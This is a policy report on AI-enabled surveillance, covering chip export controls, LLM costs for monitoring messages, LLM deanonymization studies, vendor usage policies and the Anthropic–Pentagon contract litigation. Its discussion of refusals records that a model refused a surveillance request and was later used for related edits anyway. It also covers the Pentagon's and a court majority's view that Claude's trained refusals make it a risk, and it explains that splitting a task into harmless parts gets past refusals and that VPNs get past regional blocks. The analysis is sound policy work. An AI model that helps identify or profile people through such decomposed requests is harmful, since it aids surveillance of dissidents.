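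| Make templates of 10 million faces | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ a day | less than 0.01 |

The figures for messages assume that the model only reads each message and gives a short verdict. If it also wrote a 500-token explanation of every message, the computation would rise 26-fold, and the larger model would need about 15,000 H100s. An agency could avoid most of this increase by requesting explanations only for the one message in a hundred that looked suspicious, which would add about a quarter to the original computation.

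A camera network must also detect the faces in its video, which takes more computing than matching them. Finding faces in video from 10,000 cameras, about as many as Hong Kong's police network has, would take one or two H100s at five frames a second per camera and 10 billion operations per frame. The operator could avoid using H100s by spreading the work across small processors in the cameras. A processor that performs five trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 40, one-fortieth of the lowest threshold in the American limits. BIS could not lower the limits that far without controlling ordinary phones, some of which have several times that performance.

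Chip thresholds can therefore restrict the training of frontier models, which takes tens of thousands of closely connected chips, but not face matching. They could restrict message analysis only if they covered small quantities of chips, and American rules have deliberately allowed those exports. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the diffusion rule allowed each eligible buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year on the grounds that this amount posed no significant security risk. That is about 1,700 H100s, three times the number needed to analyse the messages of 100 million people with the larger model.

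The November limit on rentals, 12 million TPP, equals about 760 H100s and would also be enough. An agency could spread a bigger job over several unconnected data centres, each below the limit. Training a frontier model that way is very difficult, but reading messages is easy to divide because a computer can process each conversation separately. An agency that downloads an open-weight model does not need to train its own.

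### China's supply of chips

The controls have made computing scarcer in China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI in September, estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with roughly six million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship chip also has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is about 25 times smaller than Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, largely because American controls prevent its manufacturer, SMIC, from getting the best lithography machines.

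In November Epoch AI examined Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, inferred the site's power supply from satellite images of its cooling equipment and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the computing power of the largest American site.

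China has more than enough chips to monitor its own population, even though it is short of the chips it needs to compete with American AI companies. Reading the messages of all 1.4 billion people in China with the larger model would take about 8,100 H100s. That is a tenth of Horinger's estimated capacity, and less than a quarter even at the low end of the range. Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to roughly 750,000 H100s, so the task would need about 1% of one year's production.

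Some direct evidence links American chips to Chinese surveillance. The *New York Times* reported in 2020 that a state computing centre in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, analysed surveillance footage with Intel and Nvidia chips. In 2024 Reuters reported, based on tender documents, that Chinese military bodies, state AI institutes and universities had bought Nvidia chips after the 2022 controls. The buyers were not mainly police, and the batches were small. Batches of that size matter little for training a frontier model but could be enough to analyse footage from a city's cameras.

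### Could the controls slow newer surveillance?

The best argument for chip controls is that more ambitious surveillance will need more computing power. An agency might use a 10-billion-parameter model to interpret what people are doing on camera, with each frame taking 1,000 tokens. Analysing one frame a second from a million cameras would then occupy about 50,000 H100s, more than the training run above. Analysing one frame a minute would need only about 830, but would miss most short events. A shortage of chips therefore limits how closely a state can watch everyone at once, and it might delay such a system for years in a country without a domestic chip supplier like Huawei.

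A second argument is that scarcity makes agencies compete with companies for chips. This seems weaker, because an authoritarian government can give its security services priority. The shortage would then fall on hospitals, universities and start-ups, including some that have nothing to do with repression.

Opponents argue that the controls mainly help Chinese chipmakers. In BIS's first consultation, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, names Huawei and Cambricon among the beneficiaries. The $70 billion is an investment columnist's figure, and Nvidia could not count on winning all of it back, since Chinese buyers now have political reasons to buy domestic chips. Still, Chinese chips are replacing American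 ones. According to Hart, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site. If each chip is equivalent to half an H100, together they would match Horinger.

Replacing restricted chips slowly and with inferior ones is good enough for surveillance, although it still leaves the United States with an advantage in the race to build the strongest models. The controls may have somewhat delayed the most demanding kinds of analysis, but a performance threshold could not achieve everything implied by the human rights language of 2022.

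### Chip controls against the five questions

The rules restrict the sale of chips above a certain performance level and, since November 2026, the rental of large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They do not cover cameras, face-matching software or older chips.

Buyers can evade the export controls by smuggling servers through third countries, splitting rented computing power among unconnected data centres, or buying from Huawei. Chips that report their location would make only the smuggling harder. Supporters of such chips want them mainly to protect against catastrophic misuse of AI.

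The controls burden legitimate users heavily while preventing little surveillance. A threshold applies equally to a protein research laboratory and a police computing centre, and the November rule halted server deliveries to four countries where most customers presumably had no link to Chinese police. American companies also lose sales.

As with other export controls, the agency that enforces the chip controls, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is separate from the users they restrict. But the US government has taken a share of the revenue from chip sales to China, which gives officials a reason to approve licences. Sellers and data centres must also investigate their own customers, whose business they want to keep.

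*Evidence of effect.* Epoch AI's estimates are good evidence that the controls limit China's total computing power. No study has found that Chinese police watch fewer people because of the controls. The most useful test would compare the computing capacity of police data centres before and after October 2022, and check whether any of them postponed a project because they lacked chips.

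## Language models as surveillance analysts, 2023 to 2026

An agency with enough chips to read a population's messages also needs software to interpret them. Until recently, it had to rely mostly on keyword filters and classifiers, which are programs trained on many labelled examples to do a single task. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, need much less preparation for each new task. An official can describe in ordinary words what to look for, and a model such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or China's DeepSeek can apply that description to new messages.

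A filter that looks for the word "protest" would miss the message "Saturday at six, bring a blank sheet of paper," but a language model might flag it because Chinese demonstrators held up blank sheets in 2022. Models can also describe what happens in a video, identify two accounts that probably belong to the same person, and write up the results as a profile. Analysts used to do this work case by case.

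### The price of reading a million people's messages

Suppose that one million people each write 2,000 tokens a day, or about 1,500 English words. Together they produce two billion tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025, it charged $1 per million tokens the model read and $5 per million it wrote. At those prices, the daily cost would be:

- reading everything: 2,000 million tokens × $1 per million = $2,000
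- a 20-token verdict on each person: 20 million × $5 per million = $100
- a 1,000-token report on one person in a hundred: 10 million × $5 per million = $50

The total of $2,150 a day comes to about 78 cents per person per year. A human reading 250 words a minute would need six minutes for each person, so the same job would take 12,500 readers working eight-hour shifts. Covering East Germany's 16 million inhabitants this way would have taken 200,000 readers, more than twice the Stasi's full-time staff.

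Human readers would cost far more than the model even at low wages. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), found that Chinese job advertisements for online content reviewers most commonly offered $420 to $840 a month. At $420 each, the 12,500 readers would cost $5.25 million a month, about 80 times as much as the model.

The estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the messages, which may be encrypted, and of checking the model's mistakes.

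### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

People who criticise a government under a false name are partly protected by the effort it takes to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how much of that protection remains. They took accounts whose owners they already knew, removed names and other direct identifiers, and measured how often language models could match the accounts to their owners. Precision is the share of the system's guesses that were right, and recall is the share of the people sought that it correctly identified.

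| Test | People sought | Candidates | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the owner of an account on Hacker News, a technology forum | 338 | anyone on the web | 90% | 67% |
| Find the Hacker News account of a person with a known LinkedIn profile | 987 | about 89,000 | 99% | 45.1% |
| Match users of Reddit, a discussion site, across film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 99% | 2.8% |
| Match Reddit users' older comments to their later ones | 5,000 | 10,000 | 99% | about a third |

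In the second test, an older method that compared lists of attributes such as employers and cities had a recall of only 0.1%. The first test cost $1 to $4 per profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. A human investigator might have needed hours for each.

The results depend heavily on how much people write. In the film test, at 90% precision, the system identified 3.1% of users with only one film mentioned in both places, but 48.1% of those with ten or more. A larger pool of candidates gives only limited protection. In the LinkedIn test, at the same precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, and Lermen and colleagues project about 27% with 100 million.

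These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people, since someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page is not trying to hide. Every person sought in these tests also had a matching account among the candidates, which would rarely be true in a mass search. If police looked for the forum accounts of 100,000 people, of whom only 1,000 had one, a system with the recall and error rates of the LinkedIn test would find about 450 of the right accounts and make about 450 wrong guesses. Its precision would fall from 99% to 50%, assuming it made wrong guesses at the same rate about people without an account. Police could still use such a list if they checked each result, but a force that detains people on weak grounds might not check.

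### What Chinese officials have asked for

OpenAI's threat reports give some of the most direct evidence of officials trying to use these models. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and correct code for a tool to monitor social media. According to the pitches, the tool would look for calls to attend human rights demonstrations and pass the results to the Chinese authorities.

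OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) covers later cases. One user wanted project plans for a "probe" to scan X, Facebook and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. Another, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs were travelling. Both users asked for documents, and neither used ChatGPT to carry out surveillance. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built either system, and it called the cases a limited snapshot of individual use. The company has an interest in appearing vigilant, and outsiders cannot check the conversations.

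Ryan and colleagues found evidence of more institutional use in procurement records, state media and official announcements. In February 2025 the city of Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek to its "City Brain", a platform that processes data for city services and police. Many local police forces made similar announcements that year. The prison authority in Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to build a graph of prisoners from their communications, family backgrounds and risk reports. But officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and Ryan and colleagues did not test the claims in detail. They describe generative AI in city surveillance as still at a fairly early stage.

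China's commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly because these languages have too few speakers to justify the expense, so the state is paying to develop models for them. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in all four languages. One of its research priorities is monitoring online opinion in minority regions and in countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes, with the ultimate goal of building a "public-opinion prevention and control platform". In September 2025 a branch of China Mobile sought a contractor to move a Tibetan model onto Huawei's chips, so this kind of monitoring may soon need no American models or processors.

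Chinese companies use AI for most of the scanning and deletion of banned posts, but they still hire people to interpret satire and coded speech, including reviewers who read Uyghur and Tibetan.

### Policies, refusals, bans and blocked regions

A company that runs a model on its own servers has four main ways to stop customers from using it for surveillance. It can forbid this in its terms of use, train the model to refuse such requests, watch for violations and close accounts, or deny service to whole countries.

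Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to everyone who submits input to Claude, including customers who use it through another company's cloud service. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes the revision partly to new patterns of surveillance misuse, but describes most of the changes as clarifications. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that clearer wording is still useful in practice, because a customer or a company's own lawyers can cite it against a questionable product.

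The three leading American makers set different limits:

| Company and date of rules | Main limits on surveillance | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring | Police may use it for office work and some analysis; selected government agencies may get permission for foreign intelligence analysis |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No monitoring or profiling with private information without authorisation; no social scoring, live biometric identification for police or crime prediction based only on personal traits | National security and intelligence work needs the company's approval |
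| Google, December 2024 | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent | Possible where the public benefit outweighs the harm |

OpenAI's list closely resembles the bans in the EU's AI Act, but it applies to customers worldwide. Google's rule is the shortest and leaves the most to the company's judgement. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to pursue surveillance technology that violates international norms.

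Under Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a government contract can permit foreign intelligence analysis, but the ban on domestic surveillance still applies. When an American agency analyses people's messages, Anthropic's rules therefore protect foreigners much less than Americans. Companies can also negotiate separate terms, as OpenAI did with the Pentagon in 2026. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) examines the loopholes in those terms.

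Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples and rewarding it for declining them. This works best when the purpose of a request is plain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit reports suggesting that police had launched the campaign anyway. The reports came from a wider effort to silence critics, which involved at least hundreds of staff and used AI models running on the operators' own equipment.

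Regional blocks are easy to get around. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies majority-owned by Chinese firms. But the accounts in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Regional blocks also do not restrict police in countries where the service is available.

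### Requests that look harmless

Much surveillance work looks like ordinary office work. A request for code that merges two tables by phone number could come from a shop tidying its customer records or from police tracking people who sign petitions. The request alone does not show which, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to programmers.

Users of the campaign accounts that OpenAI banned in 2026 had also asked ChatGPT for a system to collect posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest how to collect it. This was a reasonable compromise, although advice on storage could also help someone build a surveillance system.

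Splitting a task into parts can get around a model's refusals, even when the whole task would be clearly unacceptable. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists, and Li identified six of 24 scientists by giving models a series of harmless tasks. Lermen and colleagues later attempted 33 of the interviews without splitting up the work. By the researchers' own judgement, their system identified nine scientists correctly and two wrongly. It refused or gave no answer for the other 22. Refusals may have reduced the number of identifications, but they did not prevent them all.

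### Models that anyone can run

None of these controls works once a user has downloaded the model. In the "Peer Review" case, the code that OpenAI found most often named the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, as the engine of the monitoring tool. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, this version takes up about four gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Meta's licence forbids processing sensitive personal information without the legally required consent, but Meta cannot see what people do with their copies. OpenAI could ban the user who asked for help with the code, but it could not switch off the tool.

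Some people would restrict the release of model weights (the parameters) because it cannot be reversed. Better models also make some surveillance more effective. In the LinkedIn test, letting the model reason for longer raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision. If companies kept their best models on their own servers, police in countries without a strong AI industry might have to wait longer for the most accurate tools.

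The case against restricting the release of downloadable models is stronger where surveillance is the main concern. Small models that people have already downloaded can sort messages, and no new rule will recall them. Chinese companies also publish capable models, so an American restriction would mostly affect users who would otherwise have chosen an American one. By Anderljung and Hazell's formula, the restriction would stop a small share of the misuse and a large share of the legitimate use.

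Open weights also protect privacy in some cases. A human rights group can run a model on its own computer to analyse witness statements, without sending them to a company that keeps records and may have to hand them to a government. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead.

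### Inspecting customers to find misuse

To find spies among its customers, a company has to examine what all of them do. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.002% of conversations involved requests that broke its election rules, which would be around five in a sample of that size.

Suppose that requests for help with surveillance are equally rare, and an automated detector catches all of them but wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000. It would flag about 50 innocent conversations for every actual request for such help. Staff who reviewed them would be reading private material, often about health, politics or family, from people who had done nothing wrong. Keeping those conversations for later investigations creates another collection of data that a government could demand.

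Companies can reduce the intrusion by letting software do the first check, deleting records quickly and limiting who may read a flagged conversation. But each step makes it harder to recognise a project spread over several months and accounts. Business customers often insist on more privacy. Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, has told customers that model makers cannot see their prompts, so Anthropic's policy covers some uses that Anthropic cannot directly inspect.

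### Model makers' controls against the five questions

Usage policies restrict what customers may do with a hosted model, but not the collection of messages or the use of downloaded models.

A customer can evade a model maker's controls by disguising the purpose of a request, connecting through another country or switching to an open-weight model. Switching is the most serious problem because the maker can no longer see any of the customer's later use.

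The rules can also hinder people who investigate abuse. Journalists and security researchers identify the operators of fake accounts by comparing writing habits and stray personal details, and a police force would use much the same methods to identify a dissident. A strict ban on profiling without consent would stop both uses.

The model's maker enforces its own policy, usually with no outside body checking its decisions. The maker is separate from the agency doing the surveillance but may want that agency as a customer, and it can change its terms or grant an exception without a public vote.

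There is little evidence that the bans prevented surveillance. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, but that total includes scams and other abuses. The bans probably slowed some officials down and left them with a worse model. To find out whether the bans prevented any surveillance, researchers would have to trace the planned tools and count how many the developers abandoned after losing access.

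## Government purchasing terms and suppliers' refusals, 2024 to 2026

Both a government buying an AI model and the company selling it can set conditions on the sale, and either's conditions can limit surveillance. In the United States, these conditions conflicted in early 2026, when the Pentagon insisted on using Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans.

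### The White House purchasing memoranda

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies use and buy AI. Its memorandum M-24-10, of March 2024, covered systems that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 2024 to meet its conditions or stop using such systems. They had to test each system in realistic settings, assess its impact, look for discrimination and, where practicable, let people opt out. OMB also encouraged agencies buying biometric systems to check whether the supplier had collected its data lawfully, which could be a problem for a company like Clearview AI. A second memorandum, M-24-18, covered purchasing in more detail.

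The Trump administration replaced both memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and it presumes that biometric identification is high-impact. An agency must test such a system in advance, write an impact assessment, train the operators, monitor the results, keep humans in charge and offer people a way to appeal. The new list doesn't separately require agencies to look for discrimination or offer an opt-out. M-25-22, the new purchasing memorandum, directs agencies to write the duties into their contracts.

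An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these duties for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB. This is a weak check because the officer works for the agency that wants the system, and both the agency and OMB answer to the president.

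The deadlines also allowed agencies to use high-impact AI before finishing their impact assessments. *Wired* reported in January 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed ICE's face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, as high-impact and already in use, although ICE had not finished its impact assessment. OMB had given agencies until April 2026 to comply.

None of the four memoranda covers national security systems, which include computers used for intelligence work, military command and weapons. OMB's rules therefore require a welfare office to assess a model used to detect benefit fraud, but do not require the Pentagon to assess a model used by an intelligence unit to search Americans' location records. The Biden administration wrote a separate framework for national security systems in October 2024. It forbade agencies to use AI to track people solely for exercising their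 constitutional rights, but a president can withdraw such a framework without Congress's approval. A supplier's own terms can matter more for these systems than for others.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, based mostly on undisputed facts.

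Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because the Pentagon and its contractors ran the finished model on their own systems. Anthropic could not alter the model or switch it off, and it could not see their prompts, so an officer could have broken the surveillance rule without its knowledge.

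In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It argued that AI had changed what was possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

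On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services by instructing officials to include an "any lawful use" provision.

Two episodes gave the Pentagon concrete reasons for its concern. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials could call the company for permission if they needed an exception in real time. Michael took this as a demand for a role in military decisions. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it. Still, a commander who knew of both episodes could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would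 object to Claude's use in a future operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

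The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and a four-page memorandum from Michael supported it. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

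Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the $200 million at stake in the contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the consequences of working with it. The US government had previously used purchasing bans against Chinese camera makers under Section 889, but in this case it used a related power against an American company over the terms of a contract.

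### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified military systems on 28 February and added wording on surveillance two days later. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use its models "for all lawful purposes". The first version excluded "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but a monitoring programme with almost any constraint, such as a time limit, could meet that standard. In a leaked message to staff, written before the additions, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

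Almost every important word in the added sentences can be read in two ways. The first sentence states that, consistent with applicable laws, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through buying or using "commercially acquired" personal or identifiable information.

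The word "intentionally" matters because agencies learn a lot about Americans from surveillance aimed at other people. In 2025 the government had about 350,000 foreign targets under Section 702, the foreign surveillance law. If each target exchanged messages with three different Americans, a model that read everything would read messages from about a million Americans whom the analyst had not meant to monitor. Critics therefore think the word could allow any surveillance the government can call incidental. OpenAI says its present contract does not let the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), use its services, so this example would require a further contract. But other military units also hold data in which Americans appear.

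The word "deliberate" repeats this limit in the second sentence, which does cover an analyst who notices an American in the results and then asks the model to follow that person. A search of a whole population is harder to classify. If an officer asks for every phone that was near two protests, the officer has no particular person in mind when the search starts, so the Pentagon could argue that it was not deliberately tracking anyone. OpenAI could answer that a search designed to pick out Americans monitors all of them on purpose. OpenAI's reading would be closer to ordinary English, but the contract does not define "deliberate".

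"Commercially acquired" is the most valuable part of the addition. Government lawyers have argued that buying data needs no warrant, so a contract that only required compliance with the law might allow the analysis of location records bought from a broker. Because this contract mentions such purchases, it seems to forbid something the government considers legal. The Pentagon could argue that the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", limits the ban to what the law already prohibits. But then the words about purchases would have no effect, and courts usually avoid interpreting contracts that way.

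The phrase doesn't clearly cover records from another agency, such as the tax addresses the government passed to ICE, or posts that software copies from public websites. "Including" suggests that purchases are only one example, which helps OpenAI. A dispute could also arise over whether phone records are "identifiable" if they carry an advertising number instead of a name, though research on phone traces suggests that they are.

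"U.S. persons" is a term from intelligence law that covers citizens and permanent residents. It leaves out most other immigrants, including foreign students and people without legal status, even when they live in the United States.

OpenAI says it is confident that the Pentagon cannot use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Besides the contract's wording, it relies on running the models only in the cloud, with safety software that it controls and updates, and on involving employees with security clearances. If these safeguards work as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a violation than Anthropic had. Its added clause is also broader in one respect, because it bars intentional domestic surveillance at any scale, while Anthropic's restriction covered only mass surveillance.

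The company also says that the contract refers to surveillance laws as they exist today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The published excerpts only weakly support this. They specify a dated version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the years beside the surveillance laws, such as 1978 for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, are only the years Congress passed them. If Congress weakened that act, the Pentagon could argue that "applicable" law meant the new version.

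OpenAI's remedy for a violation is to end the contract. That threat became less credible after Hegseth showed what could happen to a supplier that refused him. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a risk, and asked it to offer all AI companies the same terms.

The Pentagon accepted surveillance wording from OpenAI days after punishing Anthropic for insisting on such wording. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon said it already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. That may explain the different treatment, because OpenAI's contract could describe the ban as part of what "lawful" means, while Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold whatever the law allowed. The difference is probably small for plainly illegal conduct and large for the analysis of purchased data, where the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what the law should permit.

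### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. Congress passed the first in 2010 to protect military systems from tampering. The second, from 2018, covers information technology across the government, and challenges to its use go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
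|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |
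| Reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the 2010 law is about covert acts such as hacking and hidden code, while Anthropic had stated its position openly. She held that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on terms. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also dropped its claim that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin found no basis for expecting that, and noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test every new model before using it.

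Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memorandum said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The California court threw out the designation and the ban on commercial dealings with military contractors, and ruled against most of the agencies that had cut off Claude on Trump's instructions. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier by ordinary means.

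In April, the D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

The D.C. Circuit's final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went the same way. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. Because of these refusals and the dispute over the overseas operation, the Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would work as needed.

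The two courts drew different conclusions from similar facts. One of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the government version. Lin saw this as a fault that Anthropic had promptly helped to fix, and saw no sign of malice. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned with whether the product would work as needed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

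On free speech, the majority relied on the timing of the Pentagon's action. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still received its 2025 contract. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on military AI, and the Pentagon kept negotiating, acting only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

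The timeline is good evidence of why the Pentagon stopped wanting Claude, but it explains less well why the Pentagon needed a national security designation when Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The 2018 law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The government's best answer is that ending only its own contract would have left Claude in other contractors' products. Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules already seem to have ways of dealing with subcontractors, and that Michael never mentioned the problem in his memorandum.

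Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the action, so she did not address the question of free speech. In May, she had told the lawyers that she saw no evidence of malice and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

Much depends on how to read "otherwise manipulate". Because the phrase ends a list of hostile acts, one can argue that it covers only similar acts, and that a published contract term is nothing like sabotage. But Congress wrote "any person" into the 2018 law where the 2010 law had "an adversary", which suggests it did not mean to limit the power to enemies. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the legislative record shows which threats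 Congress had in mind.

In its ruling, the majority counted Claude's trained refusals as evidence of a security risk. This is bad for limits on surveillance, because training a model to refuse is one of the few supplier controls that can still work after the supplier has handed the model over. A company can reduce that risk by giving up refusals or by getting the Pentagon to agree to them beforehand, as OpenAI did. The trade association CCIA also complained, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that the decision had increased uncertainty for contractors.

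The two decisions left military and civilian agencies under different rules. The 2018 designation still bars Claude from Pentagon systems and contractors' work for them, while Lin's ruling removed the basis for Trump's ban at the main civilian agencies.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case, preferably with all its judges, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse's main evidence is a small sample of three major rulings that favoured the executive and that the court has reversed since 2018.

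### The contract clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that federal agencies can use to buy goods and services. It removed Claude from its shared AI platform within hours of Trump's announcement. In March 2026 it published a draft contract clause that would have required AI suppliers to license their systems to the government for any lawful use.

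GSA's draft would have extended the Pentagon's position to much of the civilian government. A supplier whose terms banned mass surveillance would have had to drop the ban to make a sale, even to a housing agency with no interest in surveillance. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and later asked for comments on a revised version.

The final clause took effect on 19 October. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes the clause's purpose as safeguarding government data in systems built on large language models. The clause applies to chatbots, agents and office tools when the government buys them and the model handles government data, but not to a model that a contractor uses only internally. Suppliers must report a material violation within 72 hours and pass most of the clause's duties on to subcontractors that work on the model.

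When the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting policy or terms of service. Whether it overrides a supplier's restriction depends on the rights the government receives in the same contract. A right to any lawful use conflicts directly with a ban on surveillance, so the clause would override the ban. A duty to store data securely does not conflict with the ban, which would remain in force. An agency that wants to be free of the supplier's limits therefore needs a broad grant of use rights, and a supplier that wants to keep its limits has to check for such a grant in each order as well as in the standard clause.

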